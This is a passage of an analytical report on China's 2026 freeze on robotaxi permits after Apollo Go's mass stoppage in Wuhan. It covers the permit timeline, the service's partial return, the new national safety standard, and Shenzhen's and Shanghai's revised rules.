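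The freeze's end date is just as uncertain. Internet Info Agency reported Momenta's announcement without saying when Shenzhen had granted the permit, and a company can hold a permit for weeks before announcing it. Momenta also may not have been first, because Bloomberg's July article, as reprinted by The Star, called its permit "one of the first".

The freeze may have ended with the review. Bloomberg's sources said that the review finished in late June and that permits returned afterwards. Shenzhen's draft rules allow 20 working days to confirm a company's application, and 21 July was only 15 working days after 30 June. If Shenzhen accepted an application from Momenta as soon as the review ended, ordinary processing could account for the whole gap. The city also had its own reason to act in July, since its revised regulation took effect on 1 July, as Trivium China reported.

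Taking 30 June as the end of the review, the possible lengths are:

| Start of the freeze | Ended with the review, 30 June | Ended by Momenta's permit, 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April, after the outage | 90 days | 111 days |
| 14 April, at the ministries' meeting | 77 days | 98 days |
| 29 April, when Bloomberg reported it | 62 days | 83 days |

The middle row, which gives a freeze of 11 to 14 weeks, is the most plausible because the meeting reportedly gave the ministries a chance to instruct the relevant city officials all at once. If that is right, Ro's prediction in May that the pause would probably last until the end of June may have been closer to the truth than the news in July suggested. The freeze would also have been shorter than the 2024–25 pause, if that pause really lasted nearly six months.

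These figures measure the time until the first city resumed. Bloomberg's sources said permits were returning gradually and only in some cities, so the freeze lasted longer for companies waiting on slower cities. Shenzhen is the only city the July article named.

The Star's reprint is dated 24 July, but the news was out by the afternoon of 23 July, when San Vicente published an article about it in France. The article's headline, that China was again allowing robotaxis to drive, is misleading because Pony AI and WeRide had kept driving all along. In July, companies regained the chance to get new permits.

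### Signs of permits during the freeze

A new Level 4 permit issued between mid-April and early July would show that the freeze had exceptions. The best candidate is Pony AI's April permit in Guangzhou, but it may predate the ministries' meeting. Tony Han of WeRide said officials had "basically" halted new approvals, which allows for a few exceptions, but he did not identify any.

The return of Apollo Go's test cars to Dongguan and Shenzhen in late May is weaker evidence, because Baidu already had a service in both cities and could have sent the cars out under existing permits.

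One published figure, if correct, would mean that the freeze hardly slowed the issuing of permits. *Mainland China issues more than 20,000 intelligent connected vehicle test licenses*, from the car-industry news service AutoTechInsight, cited MIIT as the source for a total of more than 20,000 test permits issued in 2026. It also said that more than 57,000 kilometres of road were opened and over 220 million kilometres of testing were completed that year. MIIT's Guo Shougang had given journalists the same figures for permits and roads on 27 July. If they covered only 2026, Chinese cities would have issued nearly 3,000 permits a month, through a period when they had supposedly stopped.

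The count is almost certainly cumulative. The headline of 陈's Chinese report on Guo's briefing includes the word 累计, "cumulatively", and older totals also fit this reading. In mid-2024 Hubei Daily, the newspaper of Wuhan's province, put the national totals at more than 15,000 kilometres of test roads and over 70 million kilometres of road tests. A rise from 15,000 to 57,000 kilometres of road in two years is fast but believable. If AutoTechInsight's version were right, cities would have opened almost four times as much road in seven months as in all the years up to mid-2024.

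The figure of 20,000 permits is just as hard to believe for a single year. Shanghai issued permits for 932 vehicles in all of 2025, so reaching 20,000 by late July would have taken more than 20 cities each issuing as many permits in seven months as Shanghai did in a year. The figure is therefore not evidence that cities kept issuing permits during the freeze.

### What came back after July

Momenta's Shenzhen permit was for road testing, the lowest stage. The company already operated robotaxis in Shanghai, Suzhou and Wuxi, and had obtained its Wuxi permits in January, before the outage. Shenzhen was a new city for it, so by 21 July at least one city was again letting in companies from elsewhere.

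Three months later, Guangzhou granted XPeng a more valuable permit. Monika (2026), in *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*, reported on 26 October that the company could now run demonstration operations throughout the city. The permit allows XPeng to carry paying passengers, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026), which summarised a South China Morning Post report. People in the industry regard this stage as the last major test before a city approves full commercial operation.

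XPeng's permit is better evidence of a full resumption than Momenta's. XPeng was a newcomer that was still running an internal trial in July. If officials had still been nervous about robotaxis in October, they could have kept XPeng at the testing stage or confined it to one district, but Guangzhou approved it for the whole city.

Other places were slower, or companies were slower to apply there. Pony AI was already preparing in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, at the end of April. More than seven months later, on 1 December, *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha* (Monika, 2026) reported that the company had received road-testing permits there. This explains why Pony AI did not include Changsha in November when it named the places where it had begun deployment.

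Shenzhen was issuing permits again by 21 July, so unless Changsha resumed much later, the freeze cannot explain the last four months of that wait. Changsha may have taken longer to make its own corrections after the review. Pony AI may also have put Hangzhou, Chongqing and Hengqin first, since it had limited staff and cars to send to new places.

Permits to add cars in cities where a company already operated mattered most to fleet growth, but there is less evidence about them. The three permits above concern a new city or a higher stage. Pony AI's fleet figures do not show whether cities approved more cars, because the company counts cars when they leave the factory. Companies have less reason to announce approval for another 50 cars than their arrival in a new city, so the lack of such announcements does not mean that cities were still refusing these permits.

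On 23 July, while news of the resumption was spreading, Baidu announced that Apollo Go could test cars in Hong Kong without a person at the wheel. The tests were to start on Airport Island on 27 July, according to Global Times' *World’s first fully driverless road test in right-hand-drive, left-hand-traffic system* (2026). Apollo Go had been testing in the city since it received a pilot licence in November 2024. The permit does not show what the ministries in Beijing allowed on the mainland, because Hong Kong has its own transport department and its own rules for self-driving cars.

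The other is a permit for Volkswagen's joint venture in Hefei, which China Economic Review put in the same headline as XPeng's. It covers only Level 3 road tests, which the freeze apparently never affected. MIIT was also preparing a second batch of Level 3 pilot approvals in October, after the first in December 2025, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Those approvals are unrelated to robotaxi permits because they are for cars that carmakers want to sell to the public.

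### Apollo Go's four months off the road in Wuhan

Apollo Go's service in Wuhan stopped on 1 April, and the ministries ordered the safety review on 14 April. The review therefore cannot have started the suspension, though it may have prolonged it. Bloomberg wrote in July that the review had taken hundreds of Apollo Go's cars off the city's streets. It is unclear whether Baidu withdrew the cars on its own initiative or on the city's instructions.

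FintecDaily reported that the transport bureau employee who promised a bulletin on 2 April also said the authorities were pressing the company to make thorough corrections, and that the bulletin would cover these. Four weeks later the investigation was still under way, according to Reuters' summary of Bloomberg's article.

FintecDaily reports that several Apollo Go cars stalled and held up traffic in Wuhan in July 2024, and that a map fault halted service there the next month. These incidents slightly support Smy's claim that a stoppage led to the earlier pause in permits, although Smy dated that stoppage to late 2024.

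Apollo Go cars began to reappear in Wuhan in early July. Residents posted videos and photographs of them driving in the city, some with safety drivers, according to Bloomberg's article in The Star. The ifeng commentary of 9 July, the hundredth day after the outage, described most of the cars as parked under covers in out-of-the-way car parks. Both accounts could be true if a few dozen cars were out on test while hundreds stayed parked.

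These sightings came shortly after the review reportedly ended, and up to three weeks before news of Momenta's permit. Apollo Go may not have needed a new permit to put test cars back on the road, because the Wuhan suspension could have stopped its service without cancelling its permits. The safety drivers suggest that Baidu or the city wanted to repeat an earlier stage of testing before the cars carried passengers again.

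Meanwhile, Chen Jingkai, chief scientist of Baidu's self-driving division, announced his departure, and in June Li Yuxin became head of product for Apollo Go. The service had not had a dedicated head of product before, and separate teams had handled the app, operations, customer service and expansion into new cities, according to Chinese media reports summarised by 虎嗅. Baidu did not formally announce Li's appointment, and the summary does not attribute it to the outage. Still, passengers' most common complaint on 31 March was that they could not reach anyone for help, and one manager was now in charge of both customer service and the app.

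By 3 August, people could order rides in Wuhan's economic and technological development zone, Caidian and Hanyang, according to an ifeng news item from that day that cited another Chinese outlet. That was 124 days after the service stopped. Neither Baidu nor the city appears to have announced the return.

The new service was patchy. Passengers in the economic zone got cars easily and completed their trips, but in Caidian the app accepted orders and people then waited a long time without getting a car. Industry analysts cited by FintecDaily called the service a small, tentative restart on simpler suburban roads, away from the busy centre and main roads. That description fits the economic zone and Caidian better than Hanyang, one of the city's old central districts, though the cars may have kept to its quieter parts.

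On 18 August Apollo Go also changed the risk notice in its app. According to FintecDaily, the notice describes the technology as still being tested and validated, and lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures among the known risks. Passengers accept these risks when they order a ride. The list includes the kind of failure that probably stopped the cars in March, but this is not an admission, because a company's lawyers would want to cover lost communications whatever had caused that outage.

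### The conflict between August and November

Wuhan officials gave a more modest account around the time of Baidu's 16 November results. According to 虎嗅, they told a resident who had asked about the service that Apollo Go was carrying out road tests in the economic zone to prepare to resume commercial pilot operations in stages. Taken at face value, this means the commercial service had still not returned three and a half months after passengers reported riding in the cars.

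The two accounts could both be true in several ways:

- The rides in August may have been trial rides below the commercial stage. The published accounts do not establish whether passengers paid full fares.
- Apollo Go may have had a small commercial service in some areas while it tested cars for the next ones. The officials' answer would then have been about the expansion.
- The service may have restarted in August and stopped again before November.

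The last of these is the least likely. 虎嗅 wrote in the same article that some areas had gradually resumed service after months of corrections, and did not mention a second halt. The location also suggests continuity, since officials placed the November tests in the economic zone, where passengers had the least trouble getting a car in August.

The other two are harder to choose between. Trial rides would explain why officials said commercial operation was still to come, and why Baidu left Wuhan out of the robotaxi progress in its third-quarter results. But trial rides count as demonstration application, and the officials mentioned only road testing. They may have used "road testing" loosely, or 虎嗅 may have shortened their answer. 虎嗅 did not name the department that answered.

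A fare receipt from August or the cars' permit at the time would settle the matter. Either way, nearly eight months after the outage, Apollo Go had not returned to anything like its old service in Wuhan.

The bulletin that the transport bureau promised in April does not appear to have come out by early December. The investigation may still be open, or officials may have finished it and not published the findings. The second possibility would better explain the cars' return, since the city would have taken a considerable risk by allowing passengers back into them without knowing why they had stopped. Either way, passengers had to decide whether to ride without the bureau's explanation.

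## Have the rules changed to prevent a repeat?

The rules have changed only in part. China has issued its first mandatory safety standard for self-driving systems, which requires a car that loses its data link to reach safety by itself. But the standard does not take effect until July 2027, and MIIT had published a draft of it before the outage. Shanghai now requires companies to send staff quickly to some stopped cars. No published rule appears to limit how many cars a single fault can stop.

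### The national safety standard

GB 44721-2026 is a mandatory standard that sets safety requirements for automated driving systems. MIIT organised the drafting, and China's market regulator and standards administration issued it on 30 July 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that its author compiled with the help of language models. The standard replaces a recommended one from 2024, which was not binding in itself. In China, nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory standard.

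China's new safety standard for autonomous driving systems covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in vehicles that carry passengers or goods, but not automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). That includes robotaxis. A system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes three checks: an assessment of the manufacturer's safety management, a review of its safety documents, and tests by outside organisations on closed tracks, on public roads and in simulation.

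The standard applies mainly when new vehicle models are approved, and cars on road tests do not always need that approval. Under Shanghai's consultation draft, for example, a car outside the national catalogue of approved models can qualify for road tests by meeting basic vehicle safety requirements. To carry passengers in demonstration application, a car must also meet the national technical requirements for self-driving functions, which will presumably include the new standard from July 2027. It is unclear whether robotaxis already on the road by then will have to meet it.

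The clauses closest to the Wuhan failure concern remote assistance. 王 described them in June, when MIIT had finished the version for approval:

- A car may receive remote assistance, but its system must not depend on it for the driving itself.
- If the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must respond sensibly using its own systems, for example by making a safe stop.
- The system may not normally leave automated mode while the car is moving, unless it can switch safely to one of a few preset states, such as automated parking or a safe stop.

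These are paraphrases in a self-published article, and the exact wording could matter to a manufacturer. The final text is now public. According to the technology news site TechNode, it also covers remote assistance.

### The Wuhan outage under the new standard

Suppose the standard had been in force on 31 March, and that the usual explanation of the outage is correct:

1. The car loses contact with Baidu's platform. Having such a link is allowed. The car may keep driving without it, as Pony AI says its own cars do, or it may stop.
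2. The car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It must carry this out by itself, which Apollo Go's cars apparently did.
3. The car stops in a lane of the Third Ring Road. This is where it would probably break the rules.
4. The passenger calls for help and waits. The standard doesn't appear to set a time limit for answering the call or reaching the car.
5. About 100 other cars do the same. The standard doesn't appear to treat this differently from a single car stopping.

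The ifeng commentary from July presents the clause on lost links as the lesson of Wuhan, because a car may no longer leave the problem to remote assistance. But if losing the link triggered a minimal-risk manoeuvre, as the same commentary reports, the cars were already responding on their own, but badly, so a rule that only required a local response would not have cleared the ring roads.

The rule on where a car stops matters more. Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, told Xinhua that a Level 3 car should aim to stop at the side of the road, out of the way of traffic. He said the requirement is higher for a Level 4 car, which should aim to reach a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. A Level 4 car that stops in a live lane has not met that aim.

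However, Sun was describing an aim that some cars will be unable to achieve. A car that has lost only its data link can still detect its surroundings, steer and brake, so it could drive to the next exit. But if its main computer or sensors fail, stopping where it is may be safer than driving on. One passenger's screen in Wuhan showed a fault in the driving system. If that message was accurate, stopping might have been easier to justify under the new standard than if the car had only lost its connection.

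The standard seems to do little for passengers once the car has stopped. Manufacturers must tell users about the system's limits, but the published summaries contain no deadline for rescuing passengers. In June MIIT also put out the foreign-language version of a separate standard on emergency calls, according to Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026). That standard covers accidents, but most of the known complaints in Wuhan came from people in undamaged cars who could not reach customer service.

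The tests don't seem designed to find a fault that stops a whole fleet. A vehicle model could pass every track test, and a hundred cars of that model could still stop at once when a shared platform fails. The review of safety documents might catch this, since manufacturers have to manage risks after their cars enter service, and a reviewer could ask what happens if the platform goes down. But the platform may belong to a taxi operator rather than the manufacturer under review.

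Even so, better stopping behaviour would make a mass failure much less dangerous. If a hundred robotaxis pulled into side streets and lay-bys, their passengers would have to find another taxi, but they would not be stranded among lorries on an elevated road.

### Did the outage change the standard?

MIIT opened its consultation on 12 February, almost seven weeks before the outage, so the outage did not lead to the standard. According to Digital Policy Alert, that draft already required a car to move to a minimal-risk condition if its system failed or it left the conditions it was designed for. It also covered backup systems and data recording for investigations.

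The start date probably did not change either. S&P Global's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems* already listed it as 1 July 2027 when the standard was a draft, but the report is undated and may refer to the June version.

The clauses on remote assistance are the most likely addition. 王 describes them in the June version. Digital Policy Alert's summary of the February version does not mention them, but it is only one paragraph long and could easily have left them out. MIIT had time to add them, because the consultation stayed open until 13 April and the ministry then had two months to revise the text. They may also have come from the United Nations regulation on automated driving, since MIIT says the Chinese standard covers all of that regulation's core technical requirements.

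It is similarly unclear where a car must stop. Digital Policy Alert gave controlled braking and a safe roadside stop as examples of what the February draft allowed, while Sun referred in August to a safe area clear of traffic. The drafters may have tightened the rule after Wuhan, or one description may be more precise than the other.

Lexis China's list of revisions in the June version probably compares it with the 2024 standard rather than the February draft. The first revision listed is a title change to make clear that the standard concerns safety requirements, but the February draft already had "safety requirements" in its title. The list therefore doesn't establish what MIIT added after the outage. A clause-by-clause comparison of the February and June texts would show this, but nobody appears to have published one.

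### Shenzhen opens up during the freeze

Shenzhen was making robotaxi permits easier to get while new ones were reportedly frozen. It revised its regulation on intelligent connected vehicles on 25 May, effective 1 July. Trivium China called this the first major revision of China's earliest local law on self-driving cars and said the main change was wider access for Level 4 vehicles. Bloomberg's July article in The Star said the city had lowered the barriers to entry and would explore opening its whole area to robotaxis.

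The city's revised rules for road testing and demonstration application took effect on 1 June. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that they cover tests with nobody in the car and the recognition of test results from other places. Under the draft revision, applications, approvals and supervision would normally go through a single online government platform.

Shenzhen had already strengthened monitoring before the outage. Since 1 March, Level 3 and Level 4 cars have had to connect to a government platform and upload safety data before they can be registered in the city. In Wuhan, the first known reports of the outage came from people phoning the traffic police. Shenzhen's platform might let officials notice a mass stoppage sooner, although a communication failure could also stop the cars from sending data.

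The accounts of the revised regulation do not mention new suspension powers. The suspension clause in the city's draft testing rules applies only after a car has failed or crashed.

Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, moved even earlier. On 23 April, nine days after the three ministries' meeting, it issued measures allowing paid pilot services with nobody in the driver's seat. Detailed rules followed in May:

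- Before its first tests with an empty driver's seat, a company generally needs 15,000 kilometres of road testing in the district with the same vehicle configuration.
- It then needs 8,000 kilometres of driverless testing before its first driverless demonstration.
- Before joining a first driverless commercial pilot, each car must complete 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of driverless demonstration.

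Pingshan also requires companies to monitor their cars remotely and to be able to intervene or arrange human control, which is compatible with the national standard's clause on remote assistance. Pingshan's rules, like Chongqing's motorway rules, did not in themselves break the freeze.

### Shanghai sets a deadline for rescue

Shanghai's new measures contain the rule that most directly addresses what passengers went through in Wuhan. If a driverless car breaks down during road testing or demonstration application and cannot continue, the company must send staff to the scene within 15 minutes of the failure. The consultation draft had allowed two hours, which would have permitted a delay about as long as Lu Guanggu's in Wuhan.

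Shanghai's industry, transport and police authorities issued the measures on 27 October, effective 30 October. The outage may have influenced the shorter deadline, but the city needed new measures anyway because the old ones were due to expire on 31 October.

The 15-minute deadline has two weaknesses. It seems to apply to when staff are sent, not when they arrive, so a passenger could still wait much longer. It also covers only road testing and demonstration application. Under the consultation draft, separate city rules govern demonstration operation, a later stage in which larger paid fleets are likely to run.

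Shanghai also requires one remote safety officer for each car without a safety officer on board. With approval, a company can reduce this to one officer for every three cars. A company running 100 such cars would need between 34 and 100 officers on duty. That should make it easier for stranded passengers to reach someone, unless the fault that stopped the cars also cuts off the officers.

The consultation draft would also require that a car's minimal-risk manoeuvre be able to include a lane change, which would help it get off a busy road. Companies running cars with nobody on board would need a remote-control platform with a backup control link. If a communication failure caused the outage in Wuhan, a backup that did not depend on the same equipment might have prevented it.

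Another of Shanghai's rules could help cause the kind of mass stoppage the city wants to avoid. Companies must continuously send data to a city platform, and if transmission is interrupted, they must suspend activities until they have dealt with the problem. A company could comply by letting its cars finish their trips and taking no new orders. But if it programmed every car to stop as soon as the data stream broke, an interruption could stop many cars at once.

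The draft makes it simpler to get permits for additional test cars. The company has to explain why it needs them, but cars with the same hardware and software need only a spot check instead of repeating the full set of tests. The final measures are stricter about software. During demonstration operation, the city's joint working group must approve updates before the company installs them. That would be a useful safeguard if a faulty update caused the Wuhan outage.

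After serious events such as crashes that set off an airbag, injuries, deaths or incidents with a major social impact, a company must suspend the activity concerned immediately, report within 24 hours and submit an analysis within five days. The Wuhan outage would probably count as an incident with a major social impact, even though police reported no injuries. These duties fall on the company involved, so they give no basis for stopping competitors from getting permits.

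Since 25 September, Jiangmen, a smaller city in Guangdong, has required self-driving cars to have backup systems that can bring them to a minimal-risk condition if communication is interrupted. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists no new rule for Wuhan since the outage. The guide is selective, so the city may have changed its requirements in a document the guide omits, or in private instructions to Baidu.

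### National rules still in preparation

Bloomberg reported in July that Beijing was drafting rules on high-level autonomous driving, covering the safety and quality of vehicles and their AI. It did not name a document. It may have meant the safety standard, which was a week from being issued, or one of several other texts:

| Text | What it would do | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Road Traffic Safety Law | Regulate self-driving cars on public roads nationwide | Draft, after a first reading in August |
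| Traffic-rule test standard | Set out how to test whether cars obey traffic rules | Draft, open for comment since September |
| Safety-event data standard | Connect cars and company platforms to a national monitoring platform | Being drafted |
| Six guides on AI in vehicles | Advise on security, testing and risk management | Drafts, open for comment until 10 December |

The draft law is the most important of these. Article 101 would let the authorities order a manufacturer or importer to suspend a self-driving system that put road safety at risk, and require a recall or repair. That would provide a national legal basis for stopping a faulty system in every city, which could reduce the need to hold up other companies' permits. Article 97 would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed in automated mode, unless it proved that the self-driving function was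 not involved. Those violations might include stopping in a live lane.

The safety-event data standard comes closest to addressing the failure of a whole fleet. If company platforms had to report to a national system, officials could spot the same fault in several cities and check whether other companies had it too. Xinhua reported in August that MIIT planned to work on this standard next. The project formally began on 30 September and has an 18-month schedule, so it may not be finished until spring 2028.

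Authorities have also made some progress on the departments' April promise to assess the technology's maturity and safety. In September, nine agencies issued a national industry plan that calls for mechanisms to do this. Tianjin has drafted its own assessment for companies that want to start commercial pilots. Its criteria include crash rates and the ability to respond to emergencies.

Document 97, the 2021 trial rules, still governs testing and demonstration nationwide. None of the new national texts appears to set out when officials may pause new permits across the industry, whether they must announce the pause, or what a company must do to get permits again.
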